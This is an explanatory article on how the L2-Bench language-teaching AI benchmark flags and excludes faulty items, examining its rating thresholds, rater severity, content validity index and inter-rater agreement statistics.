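# Flagging and Excluding Items from an AI Evaluation Dataset

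## What is a task-response pair, and how are faulty ones screened out?

A benchmark for artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers, which developers use to compare AI systems. Faulty tasks can make this comparison unreliable. If a question has two defensible answers and the answer key lists only one, a system can lose marks for a correct answer. An error in the key can also give a system marks for an incorrect answer. Such faults are common enough to change results. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before other researchers revised the set, and second from the top afterwards.

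Benchmarks often contain thousands of questions, and having experts check each one thoroughly is expensive. Some builders therefore have a larger group of people briefly rate the questions before release, and send only the suspicious ones to experts. Oxford University Press planned this kind of screening for L2-Bench, its benchmark of how well AI systems handle second-language teaching ("L2" means any language a person learns after their first).

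### What an item contains

L2-Bench is made up of task-response pairs, or items. Each item consists of a task, a reference answer meant to score as high as possible, and a rubric of weighted pass/fail criteria for scoring other answers to the task. Edgell, Pattis and Knight (2026) describe the 1,000 released items this way in *How capable is AI in language education?*. Each item is also tagged with the teaching skill involved and with circumstances such as the learners' age. Items do not include the answers that AI systems give when tested.

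One item is about speaking anxiety. A learner reports reading, writing and understanding English well but panicking when the time comes to speak it, particularly with other people watching, and asks for the reason. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, give this rubric for it:

| Layer | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Explains why speaking anxiety occurs | +8 |
| Task | Provides strategies to manage it | +7 |
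| Consensus | Shows understanding and empathy | +7 |
| Consensus | Raises awareness of self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability) | +5 |
| Consensus | Develops self-regulated learning | +4 |
| Universal | Language suits the learner's proficiency level | +9 |
| Universal | Response is inappropriate for cultural sensitivities | −10 |

Knight (2026) explains in *How can we decide whether an AI tool or system is effective* that the three layers of criteria differ in scope. Task criteria apply to a single task, consensus criteria to every task that calls on the same teaching skill, and universal criteria to the whole benchmark. The team's weighting guide assigns +10 to essential criteria, +5 to those that are important but not central, and +2 to those that are merely nice to have. Negative weights penalize things an answer should avoid. Some weights depend on context. Suitable language, for example,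 counts for 9 points when a learner will read the answer and 2 when a teacher will.

The score is a simple fraction:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

For speaking anxiety, the positive weights add up to 40. Suppose an answer explains the panic, suggests remedies, expresses sympathy and uses suitable language, but omits self-efficacy and self-regulated learning. It scores 8 + 7 + 7 + 9 = 31 points, or 77.5%. A penalty for cultural insensitivity would lower that to 21 points, or 52.5%. The team reports any total below zero as zero.

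A language model grades each answer one criterion at a time. It receives the task, the criterion, the answer being graded and the reference answer, and returns a pass or a fail. It is instructed to allow for other valid approaches but to use the reference answer as a guide to quality, so a poor reference answer can distort the scores of every system that attempts the task.

### How an item can be faulty

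One part of an item can be faulty while the others are sound. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checked the 2,500 questions in the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, therefore distinguishes faults in the problem, the final answer and the written rationale. A rubric-scored item also has a rubric to inspect.

The task may be unrealistic. The L2-Bench team builds its tasks from 33 context variables, such as class size, internet access and the script of the learner's first language, and aims for novel combinations that AI systems are unlikely to have memorised in training. A combination could in principle be novel because no teacher has ever faced it. The speaking-anxiety task is unlikely to have this problem because it specifies almost no context.

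Ambiguous wording can also make an item faulty. Truong and colleagues cite a prompt from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, that uses heavy slang to request a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" for a graphic novel. "Bird" means a woman, and the item is meant to test whether a model will produce a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. Other questions lack material needed to answer them, such as several in a medical set that refer to a missing photograph or chart.

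But missing information does not always make an item faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, counts a missing assumption as a defect only if the intended answer depends on it and the problem statement does not settle it. Faults are harder to judge in teaching tasks because real requests from teachers and learners are often vague. L2-Bench deliberately includes such requests (11.2% of its tasks come with minimal context), and some of its rubrics award points for identifying the missing information and stating the assumptions made.

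The rubric may fail to separate good answers from poor ones. It may leave out the quality that matters most or count one quality twice. L2-Bench tries to prevent double counting by requiring task criteria to be independent of the other two layers. A rubric may also contain a criterion that the marker cannot apply, and L2-Bench seems to have at least one. Its criteria for conversation practice include 8 points for responding in real time, but the marking model is given the text of a reply with no indication of how long it took.

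Even a precise criterion can do little to distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers had one AI model insert errors into answers to HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI with a similar layered rubric. They wrote criteria describing each type of error and had a second model grade the results. Of 118 answers with a wrong diagnosis inserted, the grader caught 27.1% using the criterion written for that error. According to the paper, such criteria work only when the grader knows enough medicine to apply them, so a criterion's wording doesn't fully show how useful it is.

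The reference answer may also be at fault. In multiple-choice tests, the problem is usually a wrong answer key. Truong and colleagues, for example, found a question in a clinical knowledge set whose key had blood lactate falling during intense exercise. In open-ended tasks, the reference answer is more likely to be mediocre. Edgell and colleagues had practising educators mark L2-Bench's own reference answers against their rubrics. The answers passed on 80.9% of criteria, when one would expect close to 100%. The team interprets the shortfall as a sign of real ambiguity in the subject, but it could also arise if some reference answers left things out or some rubrics demanded the wrong things. The percentage alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

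Cultural bias can affect any part of an item. Truong and colleagues had a native speaker review questions from ThaiExam, a Thai-language benchmark, and the reviewer found logical-reasoning questions that depend on cultural norms and have no single answer by deduction alone. Non-native speakers often miss this even with translation tools. L2-Bench addresses culture mainly through the penalty in its rubrics; Edgell and colleagues give the example of an answer that mentions eating pork in a Muslim setting. Because the penalty applies to answers, it does not correct for a task or rubric that assumes one teaching tradition, and the team acknowledges that its framework has European origins.

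Sources differ on whether a marking mistake is a fault in the item. Truong and colleagues count questions with such mistakes as invalid, including a mathematics problem on which the automatic marker accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The physics audit classes marking mistakes separately, as "grader error", because the problem and its solution are both sound. The physics audit's division is more practical for L2-Bench. The rubric is part of the item, and educators can judge it by reading it, while a single marking model serves all the items and the team tested it separately.

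The frequency of each fault varies greatly by dataset. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred AI model, describes an audit that removed 3,634 of 69,168 Arabic benchmark items, or 5.3%. The removal rate ranged from 0.6% in one culture benchmark to 18.2% in a medical one. For about half of the removed items, at least two of the three judges identified an incorrect answer key as the fault. In ArabCulture, a benchmark of cultural knowledge, the most common problem was an ambiguous or underspecified question.

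### The two ratings

L2-Bench's raters judge each item on two scales from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The team chose five points over seven because raters work faster with five, without a loss of reliability.

The *authenticity rating* answers the question "Does the task represent an authentic L2 educational scenario?" It concerns the task alone.

The *adequacy rating* concerns the rubric. Raters decide whether the criteria evaluate an AI response "well enough to distinguish good vs poor responses".

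Neither question covers the reference answer, so the team added a blind comparison. Raters see the reference answer and an AI system's answer side by side, unlabeled and in random order, and choose the one they prefer.

### From draft to practitioner study

Before raters are involved, specialists in language teaching write example tasks and prompt templates, from which Anthropic's Claude models draft new tasks, task criteria and reference answers. Experts then edit the drafts, which sometimes leads to another round of generation, and a different expert approves the result. They work in batches of at most 144 items, twelve for each of the benchmark's twelve "competencies" (broad skills such as planning a lesson or giving feedback), so that experts can improve the templates between batches. The team settled the consensus and universal criteria before any task criteria because it worried about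 "criteria drift", in which authors change their idea of a good answer while writing one.

In 2025 the team ran a pilot with 39 postgraduates at the University of Birmingham, chosen mainly because they were available. Thirty-two had English as a second language, eight had taught before, and four were taking a master's degree in education. They received five hours of training and worked in eight groups on 325 items, spending about 10 to 20 minutes on an average item. They supplied 1,128 of a possible 2,632 ratings. Every item received at least one rating and 77% received three or more. Mean authenticity was 4.24 and mean adequacy 3.93, so the students had more confidence in the tasks than in the rubrics. Their comments also led the team to treat context more systematically and to develop the 33 variables for this purpose.

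For the follow-up, the team wanted practising educators. Its March 2026 plan covered 1,300 items: 1,000 for release, 250 to hold back for tuning the marking model and detecting when the benchmark has become too easy for AI systems, and up to 50 that could be excluded. Those 50 are 3.8% of the total, somewhat below the share removed in the Arabic audit. For each item, five raters would give both ratings and make the blind comparison, and three would mark an answer against the rubric. The team estimated that this would take about 710 people and 2,400 hours.

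The study that ran from 2 to 12 March 2026 was smaller. Green (2026), in *AI in L2 Education Research Call for Participants*, asked language educators for about an hour of their time and four short tasks. According to Edgell and colleagues, 241 of 367 invited practitioners completed the study, and the team discarded the work of 20 who showed signs of careless rating or cheating. The remaining 221, from 45 countries, rated 474 of the 504 sampled items and produced 1,447 ratings. Items received about three ratings each on average instead of the planned five, and only 60% received at least three.

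### The exclusion protocol

The team wrote its rules for excluding items as part of the larger plan. They work in two stages. In the first, a set of triggers puts a flag on suspicious items, with cut-offs deliberately set so that only clear problems reach the experts. Any one of these five conditions is enough for a flag:

1. The mean authenticity rating is below 2.5 out of 5.
2. The mean adequacy rating is below 2.5 out of 5.
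3. The standard deviation of the ratings (a measure of how widely they spread around their mean) is above 2.0.
4. All raters prefer the AI system's answer to the reference answer in the blind comparison.
5. At least two raters leave substantive comments that point to a systematic problem, e.g. cultural bias, an ambiguous scenario or criteria that do not match the task.

A flag does not remove an item. The second stage consists of the following steps:

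- **Expert review.** Members of the development team decide whether the item has a genuine problem or whether the raters differ as one would expect in a subjective field. They compare it with similar items in the same competency, and consider whether they can revise it instead of excluding it.
- **Written justification.** The team documents the reason for every exclusion decision.
- **Archive.** The team keeps excluded items in a separate archive for later study of the method.

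## When does a low average rating show that an item is faulty?

The L2-Bench protocol flags an item if its mean authenticity or adequacy rating is below 2.5. This means a total of 12 or less from five raters, or 7 or less from three. For example, ratings of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 have a mean of 2.4, so the item is flagged. Changing one 2 to a 3 would raise the mean to 2.6, and the item would pass.

*Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy et al., 2026) calls a mean this low a "clear practitioner rejection". That is a fair description with five raters, because the total can only be 12 or lower if at least two of them gave a 1 or a 2. With three raters, a single strong disagreement can produce a mean this low if the other two choose the middle of the scale (3 + 3 + 1 = 7), which is hardly a clear rejection.

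The protocol keeps the authenticity and adequacy means separate because they point to different faults. A low authenticity mean shows that the task itself is faulty, and most of the item has to be discarded with it because the team wrote the task criteria and reference answer for that task. When the adequacy mean is low, the team can keep the task, and experts may only need to add a missing criterion or change a weight.

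A low adequacy mean may also have a cause outside the item, since one weak consensus criterion could lower the ratings of every rubric that shares it. In the pilot, mean adequacy was lowest for presenting language points (3.69) and giving feedback (3.77), although raters gave the feedback tasks a mean authenticity of 4.32. Both adequacy means are far above 2.5, but if several flagged rubrics came from one competency, it would make sense to check their shared criteria before excluding the items one by one.

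Across the whole pilot, mean adequacy (3.93) was lower than mean authenticity (4.24). The team tested this gap with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between the two scores in each pair, ranks these differences by size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If raters had no tendency to score either measure higher, the positive and negative ranks would roughly balance. They did not (W = 42,690, p < 0.001), so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the gap is small, at 0.28 of the standard deviation of the differences. The p-value also probably overstates the certainty, because the test assumes independent pairs and many pairs came from the same raters.

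The same cut-off of 2.5 is therefore slightly stricter for rubrics, which averaged 3.93 in the pilot, than for tasks, which averaged 4.24. The practitioners who rated items in March 2026 gave higher ratings on both, with means of 4.18 for rubric adequacy and 4.42 for task authenticity.

### The chance of a flag

A panel of three or five raters is a small sample of the people who could have rated an item. The panel's mean will usually differ from the item's true mean, which is the average rating that a very large number of suitable raters would give. Near the cut-off, this difference can determine whether the item is flagged.

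Suppose individual ratings spread around the true mean with a standard deviation of 1 point, close to the 0.99 measured across all adequacy ratings in the pilot. The mean of *n* ratings then has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.45 for five raters and 0.58 for three. For an item with a true mean of 3.0, the cut-off is half a point lower, which is 1.12 standard deviations for five raters and 0.87 for three. Under a normal curve, about 13% of five-rater panels and 19% of three-rater panels would give the item an average below the cut-off.

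| Raters | Highest total that produces a flag | Chance of a flag, true mean 2.0 | True mean 3.0 | True mean 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 4 | 64% | 14% | 4% |
| 3 | 7 | 81% | 19% | 4% |
| 4 | 9 | 77% | 11% | 1% |
| 5 | 12 | 87% | 13% | 1% |

(The boundary lies half a point above the highest total that produces a flag.)

The percentages do not change smoothly as raters are added, because an even number of ratings can average exactly 2.5, which is not below the cutoff. Panels of two and four therefore flag somewhat fewer items than one might expect. The first two rows matter in practice because 40% of the items in the practitioner study had fewer than three ratings. A single rater would flag almost a third of the items with a true mean of 3.0.

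These figures depend on several assumptions, including that ratings follow a smooth curve. Raters can only choose whole numbers from 1 to 5, but this changes the figures little. For example, if 5% of raters would give an item a 1, 30% a 2, 30% a 3, 30% a 4 and 5% a 5, the exact chance that the item is flagged is 19.6% with three raters and 13.3% with five.

The assumed standard deviation makes more difference. The variances from the practitioner study imply about 0.77 for authenticity and 0.71 for adequacy. At 0.77, five raters would flag an item with a true mean of 3.0 about 7% of the time, and three raters 13%. However, most of the practitioners' ratings must have been close to the top of the scale, where there is little room to vary. Ratings of a doubtful item may well vary more, so 1 point is probably a reasonable guess for such items.

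The calculation also assumes that the raters are independent. Ratings from five students on one pilot team, who had trained together and may have discussed the items, would give the developers less evidence than ratings from five people who didn't know each other.

Under these assumptions, a panel of three raters fails to flag about one in five items with a true mean of 2.0 and flags about one in five with a true mean of 3.0. The false alarms matter less, since an item that raters on average neither endorse nor reject may deserve an expert's attention anyway.

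### Severe raters

Some people give lower marks than others for the same work. Testing researchers call this severity, and it can pull an item's mean below the cut-off when the item has no fault. Edgell and colleagues estimated its size in the practitioner study with a mixed-effects model, which treats each rater's habitual offset as a random draw from a common distribution:

rating = overall mean + rater's offset + residual

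For authenticity, the rater offsets had a variance of 0.158 and the residual had a variance of 0.436, so stable differences between raters made up 27% of the total variance. For adequacy, the variances were 0.163 and 0.340, and the raters' share was 33%.

Taking the square root of the variance gives a typical offset of about 0.4 points. If offsets follow a normal curve, roughly one rater in forty marks at least 0.8 points below the average rater. A rater 0.8 points below average would lower a three-person mean by 0.27 points and a five-person mean by 0.16. With three raters, that could push an item from 2.7 to below 2.5, but an item at 4.0 would stay well above 2.5. Raters this severe mainly affect items that were already doubtful, unless several of them rate the same item.

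The model has no term for the item, so its residual mixes differences in item quality with random error. The 67–73% of variance in the residual could therefore be pure noise, so it can't support the team's interpretation that practitioners "track a shared underlying quality signal". The model's estimates for individual raters may also be wrong, since a rater who received unusually weak items would look severe.

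The team's earlier plan contained a better model for this purpose:

rating = overall mean + competency effect + rater's offset + item effect + error

The model's terms are all estimated together, using the items that raters have in common to tell a severe rater from a weak item. Suppose three raters give an item 2, 2 and 3, for a mean of 2.33. Their other ratings show that the first usually marks 0.8 points below average and the second 0.4 below, while the third is typical. Adding the offsets back gives 2.8, 2.4 and 3.0, so the corrected mean is 2.73 and the item no longer qualifies for a flag. But Edgell and colleagues intended the model for comparing competencies, and the exclusion protocol's cut-offs are for uncorrected means.

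Replacing the plain means with the model's own item estimates would also leave fewer items below the cut-off. A mixed-effects model pulls each item's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for items with few ratings. Suppose a third of the residual variance in adequacy reflects item quality and the rest is error. The estimate for an item with three ratings would then be only 60% as far from the average as its mean after correcting for severity. If that mean were 2.33, the model would estimate about 3.1, and a cut-off of 2.5 would flag almost no items. The team would have to choose a new cut-off or use the model only to remove the raters' offsets.

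How well any correction for rater severity works depends on which raters scored which items. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions by teams, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Each rater scored every submission, so these differences cancel out when comparing teams. L2-Bench's practitioners each saw only a small part of the dataset, so differences in their severity do not cancel out when comparing items. Even if every rater scored every item, only the comparisons between items would be fair. A panel that is severe as a whole can still put too many items below a fixed cut-off, even if it ranks them correctly.

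*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses human reviewers' scores of an AI agent's work, suggests avoiding some of this trouble by having two raters score a fraction of every batch and at least one rater work on all the batches. Adding the reviewers to a statistical model of the scores raised the variance explained from 1.4% to 16.2%. Their severity was close to zero when they recorded an event, such as whether a video froze, but appeared when they judged a matter of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Both of L2-Bench's ratings are judgements of degree. A teacher may also be strict about rubrics but lenient about tasks, so each rating needs its own set of offsets.

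A mixed-effects model of this kind also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model, which drops that assumption, to analyse ratings of hate speech. Reduced to a single question, such a model has the form

log(P(*k*) ÷ P(*k* − 1)) = item quality − rater severity − threshold for *k*

where P(*k*) is the probability that the rater chooses *k*. Each step on the scale has its own threshold, and the model places items and raters on one common scale. It still needs enough overlap between raters to tell them apart, and three ratings per item would give it little to work with.

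Correcting ratings for rater severity can also remove valid criticism. The practitioner study collected 30 ratings from people based in Japan, with a mean authenticity rating of 3.71, compared with 4.42 overall. The team attributes the difference to sampling variation, which is plausible with so few ratings. But if teachers in one country consistently found the tasks unrealistic for their classrooms, a model would treat their objection as severity and subtract it. Experts reviewing an item should therefore probably see the original ratings next to any corrected ones.

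### Careless raters

A severity correction assumes that a rater's marks rise and fall with the quality of the items, so it cannot correct the ratings of someone who clicked through without reading. When most items get high ratings, such a rater may be more likely to keep a faulty item from being flagged than to cause a sound one to be flagged. If one of three raters gives everything a 5, an item is flagged only if both of the others give it a 1. If the careless rating is a 1 instead, two ratings of 3 from the others are low enough to flag the item.

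Developers should screen the raters before the items, because one careless rater affects the mean of every item they rated. If developers first look at which items have been flagged and then decide whose ratings to trust, they may also be tempted to drop the raters who disliked their work.

Edgell and colleagues discarded the work of 20 practitioners, 8% of those who completed the study. A fixed rule excluded anyone who spent a median of less than one minute on an item (the rating stage alone should take about ten minutes) or had a screenshot rate of 50% or more. The team assessed others with a weighted score based on their speed and screenshots, then made allowances for professional attributes such as experience and current role.

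The allowance is debatable. An experienced teacher may well need less time to judge a task, but the rule also means that two people who behave the same way can be treated differently. None of the listed measures uses the ratings themselves, though, so a practitioner who read carefully and disliked everything would not have been excluded.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes more elaborate checks for DIVE, a dataset of judgements about harmful AI-generated images. Each rater saw about 50 pairs of prompts and images, plus five harmless pairs as attention checks. One check paired a photo of an Irish dog with a prompt asking for exactly that, and the right answer was "Not at all harmful". The researchers first marked 20 raters as low quality for completing fewer than 45 judgements or fewer than four checks.

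They then applied automatic flags to the raters. Five patterns could cause one:

- less than perfect accuracy on the attention checks
- a total time under 20 minutes
- fewer than two comments
- very inconsistent answers
- more than 35 "Not harmful" selections

The last pattern is needed because a person who calls every image harmless passes all five attention checks, even without looking at the images. But a tolerant rater who looked at every image could also exceed 35, so a flag led to a manual review, much as it does for items in L2-Bench. Reviewers read the person's raw answers, considered whether a mistake on a check was reasonable, and checked how long the person spent on individual images. Substantive comments could keep a rater from being judged low-quality. The researchers kept the low-quality raters in the published dataset but left them out of the main results, so others can check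 how much the exclusions affect the results.

DIVE also shows why severity alone is a poor reason to remove a rater. When asked how harmful an image was to them personally, Black raters were more likely than White raters to give the higher score, with a probability of 0.57 (0.5 would mean no difference). Women were also more severe than men, at 0.55. The researchers had recruited raters from 30 demographic groups to record such differences, some of which a filter for unusually severe raters would have erased.

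### The content validity index

L2-Bench keeps an item unless the ratings or comments give a reason to doubt it, while other developers require evidence that an item is good before keeping it. *NICE* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, had ten additional experts rate its revised items on five-point scales. It kept an item only if the ratings met a quality threshold set in advance and the experts agreed acceptably well. The final set has 137 items.

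In nursing research, the usual tool for this kind of decision is the content validity index. Experts rate how relevant each question in a draft questionnaire is, often on a four-point scale, and the index is the proportion who choose one of the top two points:

item-level index = experts who call the item relevant ÷ all experts

Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, recommend a minimum content validity index (CVI) of 0.78 for an item rated by three or more experts. Panels of three or four must be unanimous, since two out of three is 0.67 and three out of four is 0.75. With five experts, one may dissent. The figure appears earlier in Lynn's 1986 recommendations, which *Creation and Validation of the Major Pediatric Mitochondrial Cytopathies Minimum Data Set* cites when applying 0.78 to panels of ten or more. That study used a five-point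 scale and counted a 4 or 5 as relevant, so its version of the index works directly on ratings like L2-Bench's.

| Five ratings | Mean | Flag for a mean below 2.5? | Share giving 4 or 5 | Reaches 0.78? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | No | 0.80 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 3.4 | No | 0.60 | No |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | No | 0.00 | No |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.4 | Yes | 0.00 | No |

The index is much stricter than L2-Bench's rule. Any item that reaches 0.78 with five raters has a mean of at least 3.4, so L2-Bench would never flag it for a low mean. Many items that L2-Bench would not flag fail the index, including one that all five raters place in the middle of the scale. The first two rows have the same mean but different results because the index depends on how many raters support an item, not on how strongly the others object. One very severe or careless rater therefore cannot make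 an item fail when everyone else on a panel of five endorses it, but can on a panel of three.

Small panels are the main obstacle to using the index for L2-Bench. If each rater had an 85% chance of giving a good item a 4 or a 5, all three raters would do so for only 61% of good items. The developers would have to review or replace the other 39%.

Polit and colleagues also correct the index for agreement by chance. If *A* of *N* experts call an item relevant, the calculation is

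P = [*N*! ÷ (*A*! × (*N* − *A*)!)] × 0.5^*N*

modified kappa = (index − P) ÷ (1 − P)

P is the probability of getting exactly *A* votes if every expert tossed a coin. With four votes out of five, P is 0.16 and the modified kappa is 0.76, which is excellent on the mitochondrial study's scale. With two votes out of three, the modified kappa is 0.47, which is only fair. But L2-Bench's raters give high marks to most items, so a careless rater who followed the crowd would vote in favour much more than half the time. A correction for chance based on coin tosses would therefore be too small.

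A high average for a whole set of items can hide weak ones. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers calculated the index for a complete questionnaire in two ways, often without saying which. One method averages the index over all items, and the other takes the share of items that every expert endorses. If exactly four of five experts endorse each item, the average is 0.80 but the share is zero. Polit and Beck call averaging the "less conservative" method, using "conservative" to mean harder to satisfy, whereas Edgell and colleagues use the word for cut-offs that let most items through.

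An item that scores below 0.78 can be revised instead of discarded. *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire* describes a panel of 13 experts, at least 11 of whom had to call an item relevant for it to reach that standard. The researchers used the experts' feedback to revise the items with relatively low scores before finalizing the questionnaire.

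## Does disagreement among raters mean that an item is faulty?

The ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have the same mean as five ratings of 3, although the raters have split into two camps. Because an average hides such a split, L2-Bench has a separate trigger for disagreement. It flags an item when the standard deviation of the ratings is above 2.0 on the 1-to-5 scale, which Edgell and colleagues take as a sign of "systematic confusion about the task". In practice the trigger catches very little confusion, and it would not flag the split in this example.

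### What the trigger can catch

The standard deviation has two common formulas. Both add up the squared differences between the ratings and their mean, divide the total, and take the square root. Dividing by the number of ratings, *n*, gives the spread of those ratings alone. Dividing by *n* − 1 estimates the spread of ratings across everyone who could have rated the item. The smaller divisor is used because small samples tend to understate that spread.

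This choice determines whether the trigger can flag any items, though it matters little for most other purposes. If the team divides by *n*, the largest possible standard deviation on a 1-to-5 scale is 2.0, which occurs when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. No set of ratings can exceed that, so the trigger never flags anything. Dividing by *n* − 1 makes a flag possible. For example, the ratings 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1.83 when the team divides by *n* and 2.05 when it divides by *n* − 1.

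Edgell and colleagues do not specify which formula they use. A team could easily pick the wrong one, because two standard Python libraries have different defaults (NumPy divides by *n*, pandas by *n* − 1). A team that used the wrong default would get no disagreement flags and might conclude that its raters had no serious disagreements.

The table lists every combination of ratings that causes a flag and gives the chance of a flag for three hypothetical items. Its calculations divide by *n* − 1.

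| Raters | Combinations that cause a flag | Typical item | Ratings chosen at random | Half of raters give 1, half give 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,4; 1,5; 2,5 | 8% | 24% | 50% |
| 3 | 1,1,5; 1,2,5; 1,4,5; 1,5,5 | 4% | 14% | 75% |
| 4 | 1,1,4,5; 1,1,5,5; 1,2,5,5 | 0.4% | 5% | 38% |
| 5 | 1,1,1,5,5; 1,1,2,5,5; 1,1,4,5,5; 1,1,5,5,5 | 0.2% | 3% | 63% |

(For the typical item, 3% of raters would give a 1, 6% a 2, 17% a 3, 43% a 4 and 31% a 5. These shares are invented, but they have the same mean and standard deviation as the pilot's adequacy ratings.)

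The trigger responds to polarisation, where some raters strongly endorse an item and others strongly reject it. Confusion about a task would probably scatter the ratings instead, and scattered ratings rarely cause a flag. The ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of only 1.58, and five raters who chose numbers at random would cause a flag 3% of the time. Polarisation is worth knowing about, but its causes are different from those of confusion. For example, two teachers can understand a task perfectly and still disagree about whether it belongs in a classroom.

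With five raters, the trigger catches items that the rules about low averages miss, because the four combinations of ratings that cause a flag have means between 2.6 and 3.4, all above 2.5. It does not flag an item when only one rater disagrees with the rest. Ratings of 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5 have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.79, so the item passes both tests, even if the person who gave the 1 was the only rater who knew the country where the task is set.

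The number of raters strongly affects how many items are flagged by chance. If all 1,300 planned items were typical and had five raters each, the trigger would flag about two of them by chance. With three raters each, it would flag about 48, almost as many as the 50 exclusions the team allowed for. The cut-off is therefore conservative for the panels of five that the team planned but not for the smaller ones it got. Small panels also produce odd results. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have a standard deviation of exactly 2.0 and pass, whereas ratings of 1, 2 and 5 are flagged, although two of the three raters nearly agree. For future studies, Edgell and colleagues recommend releasing items in batches and holding back the next batch until every item has enough ratings.

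### Low agreement across a whole dataset

A standard deviation describes one item. Researchers also report how far raters agree across a dataset, and a poor result there is easily mistaken for evidence that many items are faulty. The L2-Bench pilot used Krippendorff's alpha, which copes with missing ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when two ratings of the same item are, on average, no closer than two ratings picked at random. Krippendorff's usual standard for reliable conclusions is 0.80.

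Because alpha is calculated by dividing observed disagreement by expected disagreement, it depends on how much the items differ as well as on how much the raters do. Suppose two raters score four good items as 5 and 4, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 4 and 5. Observed disagreement is 1, expected disagreement is 0.57, and alpha is −0.75. If the last two items are replaced with poor ones, scored 2 and 1, and 1 and 2, the raters still differ by one point on every item, but expected disagreement rises to 5.71 and alpha to 0.83. A dataset in which every item is good can therefore have a low alpha.

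In the pilot, alpha for the adequacy ratings was −0.01. It was negative in eight of the twelve competencies and highest, at 0.10, for course planning. Edgell and colleagues describe the negative values as systematic disagreement, beyond what chance would produce. That seems too strong for the overall figure, which is practically zero. An alpha near zero means that two students who rated the same rubric differed about as much as two who rated different rubrics. The standard deviation of all the adequacy ratings was 0.99, so the typical spread within an item must also have been about 1 point, half of what the trigger requires.

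So the low alpha does not show that the pilot had many polarising items. It is a bigger problem for the trigger based on mean adequacy. If ratings of the same rubric are no more alike than ratings of different rubrics, most of the differences between the rubrics' averages are due to chance, and a low average is weak evidence against any one rubric.

The team points out that most ratings were 4s and 5s, so expected disagreement was low and modest differences between raters looked large by comparison. The same effect appears in *BenchBench* (2026), a study of benchmarks written by AI models. Two raters checked 146 items for fatal flaws and gave the same verdict on 97.3% of them, yet alpha was only 0.32. Five items had a fatal flaw according to at least one rater, and the percentages imply that both raters saw a flaw in one of these and split over the other four.

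The 0.32 reflects real disagreement, not just a quirk of the formula. Nearly all of the agreement was about sound items being sound. The raters agreed in one case out of five on which items are faulty, which is the question that matters for exclusion. The *BenchBench* raters also scored qualities such as ambiguity from 1 to 5, with low agreement. *BenchBench* attributes this to differences in calibration and a ceiling effect (too many ratings at the top of the scale), and uses these ratings only as qualitative hints.

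In the later study of L2-Bench, practitioners similarly had a raw agreement of 89.8% but an alpha of 0.362 when they marked answers pass or fail against the rubrics. Edgell and colleagues see the high raw agreement as a sign that practitioners share an idea of competent teaching. But if the two figures cover the same pairs of verdicts, chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement, because one verdict was much more common than the other. They also report that agreement on the practitioners' 1-to-5 ratings was not strong, but give no value for alpha.

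### Consistent raters who disagree

The pilot team also calculated Cronbach's alpha, an unrelated statistic with a confusingly similar name. It measures whether people who rate one item highly tend to rate the other items highly too:

Cronbach's alpha = [*k* ÷ (*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the raters' total scores)]

Here *k* is the number of items. If some raters are consistently generous and others consistently harsh, their totals differ widely, so the last fraction is small and alpha is close to 1.

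For the adequacy ratings it was 0.95, which is normally considered excellent. To explain both results, Edgell and colleagues suggest that the tasks measure a single underlying concept but the raters apply different standards to it, mainly because they were postgraduates with their own implicit ideas of good teaching rather than experienced practitioners.

The second half of this explanation is plausible, but the first half does not follow from the figures. Suppose three raters score ten rubrics, and one gives every rubric a 5, another gives every rubric a 4, and the third gives every rubric a 3. Cronbach's alpha is then 1.0 and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.45, which is an extreme version of the pilot's result. The raters could have produced these scores without reading the rubrics. High consistency of this kind can come from the raters' habits (the severity discussed in the previous section)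 and reveals little about what the items have in common.

Cronbach's alpha also rises with the number of items. The team kept only the items with three or more ratings, about 250 in total. With that many items, an average correlation of 0.07 between them is enough for an alpha of 0.95.

Missing data add to the uncertainty, because about half of the ratings in each competency were missing and the team filled the gaps with averages. If these were each rater's own averages, they would make the raters look more consistent than they were. Averages for each item would make the raters look more alike and could lower Cronbach's alpha instead. The team does not say which it used. It expects that alpha is biased upwards but considers 0.95 high enough for its conclusion to stand. With the practitioners, alpha fell to 0.53 for authenticity and 0.61 for adequacy. Edgell and colleagues call this moderate,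 though on the scale in their appendix the two values count as "poor" and "questionable".

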